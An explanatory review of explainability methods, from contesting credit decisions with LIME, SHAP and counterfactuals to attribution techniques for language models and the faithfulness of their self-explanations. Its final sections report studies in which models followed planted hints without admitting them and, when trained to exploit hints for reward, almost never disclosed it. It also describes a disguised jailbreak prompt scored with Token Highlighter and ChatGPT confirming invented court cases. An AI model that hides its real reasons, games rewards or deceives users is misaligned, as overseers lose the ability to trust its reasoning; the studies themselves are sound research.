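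The bank can answer the question by changing the figures in her application and running the model again. It could then give her a counterfactual explanation, for example that an extra £4,000 of income would have been enough. This is easier to understand than an attribution, and a court can check it without seeing the whole model. But it covers only one possible change, and she may also want to know whether the bank was right to refuse her.

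### Showing that a decision was wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish changing one's circumstances to get a different decision from overturning a wrong decision. Counterfactuals were designed mainly for the first. To find out what could help with the second, the researchers define several ways a refusal can be wrong by the bank's own standards.

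The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it cannot know who they are. It therefore aims to approve an applicant if her true probability of repayment given her features, p(x), is above a threshold τ. The bank has only an estimate, p̂(x̃), where p̂ is its model and x̃ is the data it holds about her, which may contain errors. Its decision is wrong given her features if p̂(x̃) and p(x) fall on different sides of τ. Even a decision that is right in this sense can be wrong about her, because some people with a low probability of repayment do repay.

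The table shows what each kind of evidence can establish, from the strongest claim to the weakest. Anchors, a later method from LIME's inventors, finds a simple rule (such as "debt above £20,000") that is enough to produce the same decision for almost all similar applicants.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| The bank misjudged this person | facts that the model did not consider |
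| The bank misjudged her features | errors in her data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| The model makes a wrong decision about someone similar | counterfactuals or Anchors |
| The model gives a wrong probability for someone similar | LIME |

The last two rows also require a correct expectation about how the model should behave. Suppose LIME gives income a negative coefficient, and the applicant correctly expects that a higher income never reduces the chance of repayment. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the model must then give a wrong probability for someone similar to her, provided the average squared error of LIME's linear fit is smaller than the variance of income's contribution to that fit. But the model could still be right about her, or wrong by too little to change the decision. If it puts her probability of repayment at 0.60 and the true figure is 0.62, a bank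 with a cut-off of 0.65 would refuse her either way.

The researchers did not prove a similar result for SHAP. In a footnote, they argue that a Shapley-based method would do even worse than LIME here, because it relies heavily on the model's outputs for people very different from the applicant.

They recommend giving people other kinds of evidence. One is a comparison with other models that the bank could have produced by the same process, for example with different random choices during training. If the models disagree about the applicant, some of them must be wrong. The probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her is at least

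θ = min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

If 30 of 100 such models approve her, θ is 0.30, assuming that her data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used. That would give her a strong case for a human review. It is less clear that the bank should reverse its refusal, because the other 70 models also refuse her and that may be the correct decision.

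An error in her data could give her a much stronger case. If the bank recorded her monthly income as her annual income, and its model approves her with the correct figure, the bank can hardly defend the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data the bank used and try other values in the model. The GDPR's right of access already lets people check that data about them are correct, as the judges confirmed in the Dun & Bradstreet case. An accurate list of inputs may thus help a rejected applicant more than an attribution for each input.

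She could also offer facts that the model does not consider, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. An explanation of the model cannot reveal whether such facts exist, but she can see from a list of the model's inputs which facts were left out.

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside challenges to the bank's standards, but a decision can match those standards and still be illegal. If a counterfactual shows a rejected applicant that the bank would have approved an otherwise identical applicant of another race, she has grounds for complaint even if the model predicts repayment well. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses a broader definition of contestability, under which people need enough information to *demand* that the bank revoke its decision. Counterfactuals can meet this requirement more easily, since people can reasonably demand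 a review without proving that the decision was wrong.

### Should companies justify decisions instead?

Górski argues that technical explanations can become a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with the law but the customer learns nothing useful. He cites research in which lawyers did not know how to interpret the output of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. They were used to facts, evidence and arguments, but the software showed them text with the most relevant passages marked.

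Górski would rather have companies justify their decisions. A judge justifies a ruling by setting out the facts and the law and arguing from them to a conclusion, and nobody expects her to describe what happened in her brain. Górski thinks a bank should similarly give the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and show how they support its decision. If the bank bought the score from an agency, it should not just cite that score, as a judge may not simply say that an expert has decided the case.

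A rejected applicant could argue with such a letter more easily than with a list of SHAP values. But the letter could be plausible without being faithful, because a justification shows only that the bank could defend the decision, not that it made the decision for those reasons. The Court of Justice requires the company to explain the principles it actually applied, so the bank still has to find out what its model did before it writes the letter.

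### The case for attributions

The best argument for attributions is that the law often requires less than their critics do. An American lender has to name the main factors but does not have to explain how they worked, and a ranking of features is a natural starting point for that. The European judges also wanted a short, intelligible explanation rather than a complete account of the model. For a scorecard that adds up points, SHAP values describe exactly how each feature moved a score from the average. For tree ensembles, a lender can calculate them quickly and test the top-ranked features by changing them and rerunning the model.

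Companies already use attributions widely. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHAP and measures of feature importance were the most common explanation methods among UK financial firms in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. In an example from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, an insurer using SHAP could tell a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. This is better than no reason, but she still cannot tell whether her driving history raised or lowered the premium.

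Attributions therefore seem adequate for drafting an American notice, if the lender chooses a sensible comparison group and tests the reasons before sending them. Someone who wants to contest a decision in Europe also needs the data the company used and, ideally, the changes that would have produced a different result.

### What financial supervisors want

Supervisors also care about explanations because a bank that does not understand its model may misjudge its risks and lose money. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, found that only a few national authorities had guidelines on managing the risks of models. Most of these focused on the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. The guidelines rarely mentioned explainability by name, but they required banks to document a model's logic and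 have independent staff test the model.

These requirements are difficult to meet for complex models, especially those bought from other companies. In the UK survey, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers. American and Japanese guidelines let banks adjust their tests when a supplier withholds information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter, and treats a supplier's model as unfit for use if the bank using it does not fully understand it.

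Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that SHAP and LIME do not solve the problem. Their explanations can be inaccurate or misleading, and can change drastically after a small change in the input. There is also no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. The insurance supervisors suggest allowing complex systems if insurers use such tools and recognise their limits. Where the risks are high or the tools fall short, they suggest considering a simpler model.

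Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also propose letting banks use some models that do not fully meet explainability standards. Such a model would have to perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones and miss the standards by only a limited amount. The bank would have to test its stability often, keep people in control and be ready to switch it off. For capital calculations, supervisors could restrict the model to certain kinds of loans or limit how far it may reduce the capital a bank holds. The proposal is not official BIS policy.

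This proposal is reasonable for a model that detects fraud or estimates a bank's losses, but it does not solve the problem for one that rejects loan applicants. Even if a supervisor accepts that a bank does not fully understand its model, the bank would still have a duty to explain a refusal to the applicant.

### When an LLM makes the decision

The same duties apply if the bank uses an LLM to decide on loans, but they become harder to meet. If the LLM refuses an applicant in 60 of 100 runs on the same application, her rejection is partly due to chance, and no list of features can express that. The bank could make the LLM choose the most probable token every time, which would remove most of the variation, but it would still have to find out why the LLM gave refusal the higher probability.

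The LLM can also write a fluent list of reasons, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that these may look like human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion. The bank may not know what data the developer trained the model on. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that the lack of explainability may limit LLMs to low-risk uses in finance.

A bank could avoid much of the difficulty by using an LLM only to copy the income and debts from an applicant's bank statements into a form, and using a scorecard to make the decision. The bank could then give her the scorecard's reasons and a copy of the form, and she could check the figures against her statements.

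## Can LIME and SHAP be made to work on a language model?

Suppose the bank's chatbot tells a loan officer that an applicant with two missed payments can still get a mortgage. The officer wants to know which sentences of the lending manual led to this reply. To find out with LIME or SHAP, a developer has to decide how to divide the prompt into parts, what to put in place of a missing part, how to turn the reply into a number, and how many times to run the model.

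### Choosing the parts

The smallest part of a prompt that can be scored is a token, and the SHAP package scores every token of the prompt separately for every token of the reply. Wei, Luss and colleagues (*ICX360*, 2025) object that this breaks words into fragments with different scores and never explains the reply as a whole. They prefer to score words, phrases, sentences or paragraphs, which mean something to a reader. Scoring larger parts also takes less computation, because a prompt contains far fewer sentences than tokens.

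But a sentence can be too large a unit. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM that recommends a drug from a medical database and mentions both its effect on migraines and its risk to the liver. If a method identifies only one sentence as the source of the recommendation, a doctor may find the evidence for the benefit and miss the evidence for the risk. The loan officer can likewise ask for the source of the whole reply or only of the word "two".

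### Replacing a missing part

The simplest way to mask a part is to delete it, but this can leave broken sentences or change the meaning. Another is to replace it with a marker for an unknown word. This keeps the length and order of the text, but the marker itself may affect the LLM's output if such markers were rare in its training data.

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, use neutral wording instead. They tested this on FinBERT, a model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). A sentence saying that a company reported "strong earnings for this quarter" scored about 0.94. When they replaced that phrase with "financial statement for this year", the score fell to about −0.04. The Shapley values divide the 0.98 difference into 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". The result is sensible, but somebody has to write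 the neutral wording. That is easy for a sentence about earnings but much harder for a lending manual, where it is unclear what a neutral rule about missed payments would be.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a replacement by averaging over all of them. Their score for a token is

log [ P(reply | prompt) / P(reply | prompt with this token unknown) ]

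To calculate the lower probability, they average the reply's probability over every token that could fill the gap, weighting each token by the probability the LLM gives it based on the rest of the prompt. This is close to Lundberg and Lee's original definition of an absent feature. The developer no longer has to choose an arbitrary filler, but the average covers the LLM's entire vocabulary and requires access to its probabilities.

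### Turning the reply into a number

Researchers call the rule that turns a reply into a number a scalarizer. The usual choice is the log-probability of the original reply. The developer doesn't ask the LLM to write anything new. They enter the masked prompt followed by the reply to the full prompt, and read off the probability that the LLM gives to each token of that reply. The total is

log P(reply | masked prompt) = Σ log P(token | masked prompt, earlier tokens of the reply)

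If the total falls sharply when a sentence is removed, that sentence supported the reply. The method also avoids the randomness of generated text, because the LLM never samples a token. Some researchers divide the total by the number of tokens to compare replies of different lengths.

The log-probability applies only to one exact wording of the reply. If removing a sentence from the input made the chatbot say "is eligible" instead of "can get a mortgage", the probability of the original reply would fall, even though the officer would get the same advice.

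Many companies that rent out LLMs return text without probabilities. The developer then has to have the LLM write a new reply to each masked prompt and measure how similar it is to the original reply. The result depends heavily on the measure. "Applicants with two missed payments can get a mortgage" and the same sentence with "cannot" instead of "can" share eight of their nine words, so a comparison of word counts gives a similarity of 0.89 out of 1. The reply "Yes, they qualify" shares no words with the first sentence and gets 0, although the two agree.

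A developer can choose a scalarizer that fits the question better. For example, Wei and colleagues describe CELL, a method that can score whether the new reply contradicts the original. It then searches for a small change to the prompt that produces a contradiction, and that change serves as a kind of counterfactual explanation for the user.

### Two sentences that state the same fact

Suppose sentence A in the manual's chapter on mortgages says that two missed payments are acceptable, and sentence B in the summary repeats it. The log-probability of the chatbot's reply is −1 (a probability of about 37%) if the prompt contains at least one of the two sentences and −9 (about 0.01%) if it contains neither.

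If the developer removes only A or only B, the reply stays the same, because the other sentence is still there. A method that tests one sentence at a time would therefore give both a score of 0, and so would LIME if it gave weight only to prompts very close to the original. An officer who saw these scores would conclude that neither sentence mattered, although the reply depended on having at least one of them.

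SHAP does better. Whichever sentence is added first raises the log-probability by 8, and the other adds nothing, so each gets the average of 8 and 0, which is 4. The interaction between them is −1 − (−1) − (−1) + (−9) = −8, so together they add 8 less than the sum of their separate effects.

The table compares two ways of predicting the log-probability from separate scores for A and B. One is the linear model that best fits all four cases, with equal weights. The other starts at −9 and adds the Shapley values.

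| Sentences in the prompt | Log-probability | Best linear fit | Shapley values added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −9 | −7 | −9 |
| A only | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| B only | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| both | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The linear fit has an R² of 0.67, and the Shapley values have an R² of only 0.33. Both methods give each sentence a score of 4, so the officer would see the same explanation. They differ only in the starting value. The Shapley explanation must start at −9 and end at exactly −1, while the linear model can start at whatever value makes the average error smallest. The linear model predicts a log-probability of 1 for the full prompt, which is impossible because it would mean a probability above 100%.

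If a third sentence repeats the fact, R² falls to 0.43 for the linear fit and to −0.90 for the Shapley values. A negative R² means that always guessing the average would predict better. SHAP can do very badly on this test even when calculated correctly, because Shapley values are meant to divide a total fairly, while R² measures how well they predict the output across all possible masks.

### TokenSHAP

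Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, adapted SHAP for models that return only text. Their program removes some tokens or words from a prompt, lets the LLM reply to what is left, and compares the reply with the original using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rarer ones more weight. It always tests the prompts that lack exactly one token, and adds a random sample of other combinations. The score of a token is

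average similarity with the token − average similarity without it

and the program then rescales the scores so that users can compare prompts.

TokenSHAP does not quite compute Shapley values, despite its name, because it takes plain averages instead of weighting groups of tokens by their size. When it includes all combinations, its result is close to the Banzhaf value, a related measure from game theory that counts every group equally. If it tests only prompts with one token removed, it has the problem with redundant sentences described above.

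To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for LLMs. A good method should give these words less importance than the real ones. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked an LLM to rate the words, and 0.017 when they assigned scores at random. Random scores should show almost no difference, so about half of TokenSHAP's difference may come from chance or from the design of the test. The test is also easy, because a method can recognise the inserted words without ranking the real ones correctly.

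Horovicz and Goldshmidt also compared estimates from samples with the values from all combinations. Extra random combinations clearly improved the estimates only once the sample contained at least 40% of all combinations. For a 20-word prompt, that is more than 400,000 runs of the LLM, so in practice users of TokenSHAP would have to accept much less accurate estimates.

### Getting by with fewer runs

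ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) is closer to LIME. It divides the text that accompanies a question into sentences, removes random sets of them, and records the log-probability of the original reply after each removal. It then fits a linear model with Lasso, which LIME also uses to select features. A prompt can have more sentences than the number of times ContextCite runs the model, in which case ordinary regression has no unique solution, but Lasso can find one if most sentences have no effect and so have coefficients of zero.

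Xiao and colleagues measured how many runs ContextCite needs. In one test, the prompt contained about 5,000 tokens of random keys and values, and the LLM had to return the value for one key. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ContextCite identified the right entry in 82.8% of cases with eight runs and in every case with 64. For questions about Wikipedia pages, its F1 score, which falls when it selects wrong sentences or misses right ones, rose from 0.329 with eight runs to 0.405 with 64. Another 192 runs raised it only to 0.412. A few dozen runs therefore seem enough when the answer is in one or two places, but these tests provide little evidence about replies that draw on many sentences.

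A team including Wei and several of his co-authors developed MExGen to extend LIME and SHAP to generated text. It saves runs by scoring paragraphs or sentences first, then dividing only the most important ones into smaller parts and scoring those. Suppose the chatbot's prompt contains ten passages from the manual, each with ten sentences of 20 words. Testing each of the 2,000 words once would take 2,000 runs. MExGen could score the ten passages, then the 20 sentences in the two highest-scoring passages, then the 40 words in the two highest-scoring sentences. At one run per part, that would take 70 runs.

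MExGen can use log-probabilities or, if they are unavailable, the similarity of texts. According to Wei and colleagues, its modified version of LIME was more effective than the standard one in Captum, another software library, with the same number of runs. However, MExGen can miss important text in the early rounds. If the fact about missed payments is in two passages and the first round removes only one passage at a time, both get a low score and MExGen never analyzes the text within them. Removing several passages together reduces this risk but takes more runs.

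With white-box access, a developer can avoid repeated runs. Token Highlighter calculates how strongly the log-probability of a reply, which can be hypothetical, responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each input token. In one example, a user disguises a request for ways to hurt people as advice for training recruits, and the developer asks which sentences would make the LLM begin with "Sure, I'd like to help you with this". The sentence with the actual request scored highest, at 0.190, followed by the one that told the LLM to play a warrior, at 0.152. Such scores can help find the part of a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. But they measure sensitivity to tiny changes, so they may not show what would happen if a whole sentence were removed.

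### TokenShapley and its stand-in for the model

TokenShapley, a method by Xiao and colleagues, calculates exact Shapley values for single tokens without masking the prompt. It can do this because it explains a much simpler predictor, built from the source text, instead of the LLM itself.

The program stores each source token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the words before it. To explain a token in the reply, the program makes an embedding of the question and the reply up to that point, finds the stored entries with the most similar embeddings, and has them vote on the next token. A source token gets a high value if adding it to the store often makes the vote pick the correct token. Mathematicians have found a way to count all the combinations of source tokens for nearest-neighbour predictors without listing them, so the work grows with the square of the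 number of tokens instead of doubling with each one.

In 1,319 examples from the QuoteSum dataset, people had marked short answers and the passages they came from. TokenShapley found the right passage for 92.5% of them with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while a method that compares the LLM's internal representations of tokens found it for 83.9%. On another dataset, with 197 examples, the figures were 82.2% and 70.8%.

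The next table compares TokenShapley with ContextCite on three other tests. The last test removes the sentences that each method ranked highest and measures how far the log-probability of a news summary falls, with a larger fall being better.

| Test | ContextCite, 8 runs | ContextCite, 64 runs | TokenShapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right entry in a list of keys and values | 82.8% | 100% | 100% |
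| Finding the answer in a Wikipedia page (F1) | 0.329 | 0.405 | 0.417 |
| Fall in log-probability of a news summary | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.01 |

The first two tests check whether a method finds where the answer is in the text. A program could pass them without any information about the LLM, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a simple search for matching text would get 100% on the first. Only the last test measures which sentences influenced the model, and ContextCite with 64 runs did better on it. ContextCite directly optimises this measure, as Xiao and colleagues point out, but the measure is also much closer to what "faithful" means.

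TokenShapley is therefore useful for an officer who wants to find the passage that supports a number or a name. But it can miss a source that uses different words, because a source token can get a positive value only if it is identical to the token in the reply. For example, "2" in the manual does not match "two" in the chatbot's reply.

### Sparse interactions and SPEX

Separate scores for each part cannot represent the −8 in the example of sentences A and B. They also fail on ordinary language, such as the film review quoted in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) that says "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" are both negative words, but together they are praise. A method that doesn't model interactions gives each word a positive score, which would mislead anyone who read the scores one by one.

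Interactions are hard to include because there are so many of them. A prompt with 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five. Earlier methods listed every interaction up to a certain size and became impractical for inputs with more than about 20 parts. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few interactions have much effect, which researchers call sparsity.

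SPEX writes the LLM's output in a form that makes the interactions easy to separate. In the example, let a be 1 if sentence A is present and −1 if it is absent, and define b in the same way for sentence B. The log-probability is then exactly

−3 + 2a + 2b − 2ab

This is a Fourier transform, and the numbers in front of a, b and ab are its coefficients. Each term contributes the square of its coefficient to the variation in the output, for a total of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. A linear model leaves out the ab term, so it accounts for 8 of the 12, which is the R² of 0.67 found above.

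With 100 sentences there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible coefficients, but SPEX needs to find only the large ones. It does so in three steps:

1. It runs the LLM on a carefully designed block of 256 masks. From the results it calculates 256 sums, each of which mixes a huge number of coefficients. Because so few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large one.
2. It repeats the block about 40 times and each time switches a different set of sentences from present to absent or the reverse. A large coefficient changes its sign whenever the set contains an odd number of the sentences in its interaction. The pattern of signs therefore identifies those sentences. SPEX chooses the sets with an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications for reading a message despite noise, so it can tolerate some wrong signs.
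3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from the sums, which often reveals others, and repeats the search.

SPEX uses three different blocks, so that coefficients hidden in one can show up in another. A prompt with 93 to 215 parts needs 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs. The number grows slowly with prompt length, reaching only 43,008 for 1,000 to 2,000 parts. The runs don't depend on each other, so a developer with enough computers can do them all at once.

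Kang and colleagues tested how well each method's explanation predicted the model's output for 10,000 new random masks per text. They used a small classifier for film reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the questions. The last three columns give the average R².

| Text | Number of parts | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
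| Questions that require counting or sorting facts in a paragraph | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| Questions that combine facts from several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| The same kind of questions, shorter texts | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |

Kang and colleagues call SHAP's seemingly terrible results unsurprising, for the reason illustrated by sentences A and B. The loan officer probably wouldn't care about this test for its own sake either, because random masks remove about half the text and she wants to know about the prompt that the chatbot actually received. The comparison between SPEX and LIME is fairer, since both try to fit the model's output. Including interactions improved the fit a great deal for short texts in which the answer depended on combining facts, but barely improved it for long paragraphs.

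Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o mini. In a variant of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading *away* from five people, and the reader can pull a lever to change its direction. The model had to say whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. It wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the mistake to the word "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among the two uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model recognised the puzzle and gave the answer that fits the original version.

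A second model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama, answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which says that pulling the lever may strain the reader's muscles. This is odd, because the sentence gives another reason not to pull it. But accuracy rose to 20.8% when the researchers deleted the sentence. This result is better evidence than the scores because it directly measures the sentence's effect on accuracy.

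### ProxySPEX

More than 20,000 runs are far too many to explain one reply from a large LLM. Butler and colleagues developed ProxySPEX to reduce the number. They noticed that large interactions usually contain smaller ones that also matter. If sentences A, B and C have a strong effect together, some pairs of them usually do too. To measure this, they removed one part at a time from the strongest interactions in two tasks. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest interactions.

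Decision trees are good at finding patterns of this kind because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX runs the LLM on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the ones before, to predict the results. It then calculates the interactions exactly from the trees, without running the LLM again, and keeps the largest. In two of the tasks, about 200 interactions were enough to preserve the accuracy of the full set. A developer who wants ordinary attributions can calculate Shapley values from the interaction coefficients with a simple formula.

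Butler and colleagues estimated that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 parts, and ProxySPEX reached the same faithfulness with about a tenth as many. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's explanations were 15% to 25% more faithful than those of a linear model fitted with Lasso. They left SHAP out of the comparison because its R² had been below zero in earlier tests. They also removed the parts that each method ranked as most important from the full prompt and measured how much the output changed. The parts ProxySPEX chose had over 20% more influence than those the linear model chose. This test is closer to what the loan officer needs because it starts from the original prompt.

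Even 2,000 runs take a lot of computation. If the chatbot's prompt has 2,000 tokens and each mask removes half of them, the LLM has to process about two million tokens to explain one reply, compared with about 64,000 for ContextCite with 64 runs. The extra computation makes sense for a mistake that could affect thousands of customers, but hardly for every question a loan officer asks. A list of 200 interactions is also hard to read, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores. The trees do less well if an important interaction contains no smaller ones that matter.

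The same method can explain the effect of things other than words, such as attention heads, the components of an LLM that move information between tokens. Butler and colleagues examined three groups of 96 heads, from the first, middle and last layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They masked a head by setting its output to zero, and the scalarizer was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. For each group they tried 5,000 random combinations of masked heads, which took about two and a half hours on one high-end chip.

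They then used the results to choose which heads to remove and tested the smaller models on the remaining 111 questions. The models selected using ProxySPEX were more accurate than those selected by the linear method and the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered much more in the last layers than in the first. A developer who judged each head separately could therefore remove two heads that each seem unimportant only because the other can replace it, like sentences A and B.

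In another study, the parts were the 50,000 training images of an image classifier. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the results of 300,000 earlier training runs, each on a random half of the images. It found near-duplicates whose combined influence was smaller than the sum of their separate influences, and images from different classes that helped the classifier only in combination. Few developers could afford 300,000 training runs of an LLM.

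### Larger models

The LLMs in most of these experiments were small by current standards. Kang and colleagues mainly used one with 3 billion parameters, and neither Butler and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues used one larger than about 8 billion. Shilpika and colleagues have a newer method, but they tested it with eight models on only seven prompts.

Some researchers have applied attribution methods to commercial models, as in the trolley puzzle with GPT-4o mini. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025), a master's thesis, uses a variant of LIME on GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5. It compares the meaning of the replies instead of their probabilities, and some of its tests used only 30 or 60 altered prompts. These tests show that the approach can run on a commercial model at an acceptable cost, but not that so few runs are enough for a long prompt.

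A larger model might combine more parts of a prompt at once, and SPEX and ProxySPEX would then need more runs or miss some of the interactions. A developer can check for this by holding out some of the masked prompts, using the explanation to predict the LLM's output for them, and calculating R². A low R² means the explanation leaves out much of what drives the output, and the developer can then either do more runs or reject the explanation.

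### Influence and truth

Even a perfect attribution would show the loan officer only which sentences affected the reply. Butler and colleagues distinguish which combinations of inputs matter from how the model computes its output from them, and their method addresses only the first. Suppose the manual says, "Two missed payments in the past year rule out a mortgage", and the chatbot overlooks "rule out". Removing the sentence could make the wrong reply much less probable, because the LLM took the number two and the word "mortgage" from it. The sentence would then get a high score even though it contradicts the reply.

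The score is still useful if the officer treats it as a reason to read the sentence, because she would notice the contradiction at once. But she would not notice if the manual was out of date, and the chatbot's advice would then be wrong even if the attribution to the old rule was entirely faithful.

The developer can also remove all the manual passages at once. If the log-probability of the reply hardly changes, the LLM probably relied on what it had learned in training rather than on the manual. The reply may be correct, but the officer should not present it to a customer as the bank's policy until she has found the rule herself.

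## Can an explanation written by a language model be trusted?

The loan officer could skip attribution and ask the chatbot why it said that two missed payments are acceptable. She would get a clear answer in seconds, with one more run of the model. The bank could also use an LLM to explain its credit model, by giving the LLM an applicant's SHAP values and asking for a paragraph that the applicant can understand. In the first case the LLM explains its own output, and in the second it puts a calculation about another model into words. LLMs can easily write plausible text in both cases, but the text may not be faithful.

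### Asking a model to explain itself

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a chatbot's answer to "why did you say that?" does not describe how it produced its reply. The model answers by running again and predicting another series of tokens. It has no record of the weights and internal activity behind the first reply, so it cannot report on them. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is meant to describe. He thinks asking for the answer and the reason in a single prompt does not solve this problem. The request may change the answer, but the model still has no record on which to base its stated reason.

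Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and was told that it was and that he could find it in two well-known legal databases. That answer came from the same source as the citations and was no more reliable.

Sarkar contrasts such texts with LIME and SHAP, which he says reflect facts about the model's mechanism. But LIME's explanations come from an experiment on the model, not from looking inside it. A chatbot's statement that it relied on a sentence in chapter 4 of the lending manual isn't based on such an experiment, but it may still be true, and the officer can test it by deleting the sentence and asking again. Sarkar himself cites a study in which LLMs identified the important parts of their input about as well as LIME did. His argument therefore shows that a self-explanation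 deserves no special authority, but it doesn't show that the explanation must be wrong.

Sarkar believes these texts can still support decisions, because users mostly need to know whether an output is correct and how to fix it. If an LLM writes a spreadsheet formula, explaining what the formula does helps the user more than explaining the LLM's layers, and the user can check the explanation against the formula. He suggests that a chatbot asked "why?" should say that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against its answer. This would suit the loan officer, because an argument against the answer might lead her to a rule the chatbot had overlooked, regardless of how it produced the answer.

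### Does written reasoning affect the answer?

Sarkar's argument is strongest for explanations that come after the answer. In a chain of thought, the LLM writes its reasoning first, and every token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the reasoning can influence the answer. The survey *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) even classes chain of thought as a form of "intrinsic interpretability", a category for models that people can understand by design. That classification is right only if the answer depends on the written steps.

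Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether it does. They gave a chatbot model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, with an average length of four sentences. Then they interfered with the reasoning in four ways:

- They cut it off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
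- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, and let the chatbot continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with dots.
- They had a model reword it.

In one example, the chatbot's answer clearly depended on its written steps. A multiple-choice question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of these people own at least four. The chatbot correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

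The table shows how often the answer changed in four of the eight sets, averaged over the points where the researchers cut or altered the reasoning.

| Questions | Changed when reasoning was cut short | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
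| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model's answers depended on its reasoning for algebra questions but hardly depended on it for easy science questions, which the model could answer without it. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer without improving accuracy.

Dots in place of reasoning did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just from the extra computation that more tokens allow. Rewording the reasoning hardly reduced accuracy, which suggests the model's choice of words did not contain hidden useful information.

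Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, reasoning affected the answer less when the model was larger or the sum was easier. The researchers conclude that more capable models often produce less faithful reasoning. But they acknowledge that reasoning can be faithful even if the answer was already settled. A model that can solve an easy sum without writing anything down may still correctly describe how it did so. Their tests are better at showing that a model ignored its reasoning than at showing whether the reasoning was true.

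### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

A chain of thought can also affect the answer while leaving out the main reason for it. Researchers test for this by planting a reason themselves. They take four steps:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, usually a wrong one.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
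4. They check whether the chain of thought admits that the hint played a part.

The result is

admission rate = cases in which the model followed the hint and admitted it / cases in which it followed the hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They gave models example questions whose answers followed a misleading pattern, or attributed an answer to an expert. According to Lanham and colleagues, the models gave the answer that the pattern suggested, but justified it on other grounds and never mentioned the pattern.

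These models wrote out their reasoning in response to a prompt. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence of honesty. Training that rewarded models for correct answers made their chains of thought more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints for a higher reward, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

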